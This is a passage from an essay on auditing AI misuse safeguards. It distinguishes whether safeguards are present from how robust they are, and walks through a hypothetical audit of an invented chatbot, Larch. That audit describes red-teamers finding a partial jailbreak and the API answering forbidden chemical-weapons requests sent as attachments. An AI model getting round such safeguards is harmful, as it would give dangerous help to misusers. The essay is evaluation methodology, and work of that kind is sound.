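| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspect sites at short notice and verify the hardware, with several independent teams | Completely new ways to evade verification | Several million dollars a year |

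In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only AAL-1 could be achieved immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for advanced AI in general, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They described their cost estimates as very uncertain.

Confidence is separate from both presence and robustness because it describes the evidence rather than the product. As Brundage and colleagues note, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Finding one working universal jailbreak would justify that conclusion about robustness, even in a three-week audit, whereas three weeks of failed attacks would justify much less confidence that the product was robust.

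The plain-request test also shows the difference. 300 refusals out of 300 put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The 1% is an upper limit on the product's failure rate, and the 95% is how much confidence the evidence supports in that limit. Another 300 refusals would lower the limit to 0.5% at the same confidence, even though the product hadn't changed.

One audit can justify high confidence about presence and low confidence about robustness, so a single assurance level isn't enough. The levels depend heavily on how far the auditor has to trust the company. An AAL-4 auditor could establish which filter runs on every server and still miss a jailbreak that nobody has thought of. More access helps with robustness, and AAL-2 includes extensive red-teaming, but no level specifies how hard the red team must try.

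### Cost, expiry and disclosure

A common objection to robustness findings is that adaptive testing costs too much and too few people can do it. The computing can be cheap, but skilled testers are scarce. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors and letting specialist firms work under a lead auditor. They also warn that auditors may avoid the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, and propose legal protection for those who test in good faith.

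The shortage is a reason not to demand a long attack on every product, but auditors can still report the two findings separately. An auditor who lacks the resources for the attack can write "present; robustness not tested", which takes no extra work and doesn't mislead readers. Small companies that build on another developer's model can reuse that developer's robustness result, but only with care. Brundage and colleagues warn that components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when a company connects a model that refuses harmful requests to tools that let it act over many steps.

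Robustness findings also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to downgrade the finding when those conditions change. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. Developments outside the developer's control can also be a trigger. The UK's AI Security Institute says its testing can be affected by the discovery of new ways round safeguards.

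Audits should also keep the two findings separate because robustness findings usually expire sooner than presence findings. A merged verdict would expire when either part did, so the auditor would have to inspect every configuration again after each new attack. An expired finding is still useful as history, especially if the constraint failed, because it shows how much effort was once enough to defeat the constraint.

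Publishing a weakness could also help attackers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The public can learn that four testers got some answers after 61 hours without learning what they typed. According to techUK, the UK institute publishes selected results but keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Even a summary may encourage attackers to try a product, so the auditor should give the company time to fix the weakness first. If the company can't fix it, customers have a strong claim to know that it exists, even though attackers will learn of it too.

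### The UK institute's principles

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a five-step process for developers who evaluate their safeguards against misuse:

1. *State the requirements.* The developer turns a rule about users into a requirement for the safeguards. "Users may not seek help with chemical weapons" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from getting such help". The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions.
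2. *Make a plan.* The developer lists safeguards that stop people with access from getting harmful help, safeguards that keep attackers from getting access, and measures that keep both kinds effective over time.
3. *Document the evidence.* This can include red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks. Outside parties should gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's own.
4. *Plan regular reassessment.* New jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was good enough at release.
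5. *Decide whether all this is sufficient.* The developer writes a justification, shares it with relevant outsiders for criticism and may publish a redacted version.

The process makes a claim of robustness testable because the developer has to say what the safeguards should withstand before judging whether they do. But it ends in a single decision about sufficiency, and its third step groups static tests with red-teaming. A developer could therefore decide that its safeguards are sufficient based mostly on evidence that they are present, although a careful reviewer would object.

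An auditor could make two findings from the same documents. Comparing the plan with the products on sale would show whether the safeguards are present, and comparing the attack evidence with the requirements would show how robust they are. The AI Security Institute has since published a worked safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

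### A worked finding

Suppose that an auditor examined an invented chatbot called Larch in November 2026. The company's rule is that Larch gives no help with chemical weapons, whether the user types a request or attaches it as a document. The presence finding might look like this:

| | Presence |
|---|---|
| **Finding** | Present in the web and phone apps. In the API, present for typed requests and absent for attached documents |
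| **Configurations inspected** | Web app, phone app and API. The auditor did not inspect the version that a cloud partner sells |
| **Plain-request results** | The auditor sent 300 forbidden requests to each configuration, 40 of them as attachments. Both apps refused all 300. The API refused all 260 typed requests and answered 36 of the 40 attachments |
| **Mistaken refusals** | 7 of 200 harmless chemistry questions in each app, 5 of 200 in the API |
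| **Check for ignorance** | A version without safeguards gave usable answers to 281 of the 300 forbidden requests |
| **Confidence** | 95% that each app fails on fewer than 1% of similar requests. The auditor relied on the company's own list of products |
| **Expiry date** | 30 November 2027 |
| **Retest triggers** | A new model, filter, threshold or interface |

The robustness finding covers only the web app:

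| | Robustness |
|---|---|
| **Finding** | The original version gave some usable help to an attacker of the kind below. The repaired version gave none in 90 hours of attack |
| **Threat model** | One person with a chemistry degree, a paid account, public knowledge of the filters and three months to spend |
| **Testers** | Four people who had broken other chatbots. The company gave them a description of its filters |
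| **Budget spent** | 400 person-hours and $5,000 in queries, both agreed in advance |
| **Outcome** | After 61 person-hours, the testers had a technique that worked on 5 of 40 questions. They found no universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 30. The company blocked the technique after 310 hours, and the testers spent the last 90 on the repaired version |
| **Untested attacks** | Attacks through the API, prompt injection, languages other than English, several accounts working together, and teams with government funding |
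| **Confidence** | High that the original version failed, low that the repaired version will hold |
| **Expiry date** | 28 February 2027 |
| **Retest triggers** | Any trigger for the presence finding, a published jailbreak that works on a similar chatbot, or a much stronger attacking model that anyone can use |

The repair may have made Larch much harder to attack, but 90 hours without a success shows with 95% confidence only that a success takes at least about 30 hours on average. The original version withstood attack for 61 hours. If the company required that such a person get no usable help at all, the original version failed, and the company would need a longer test to show that the repaired version meets the requirement.

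An auditor limited to a one-word verdict could still have called Larch's safeguards "effective", because both apps refused every plain request and nobody found a universal jailbreak. A business planning to process customers' documents through the API would then have missed the finding that mattered most to it. The attack team worked only on the web app, so it would not have found the gap in the API either.
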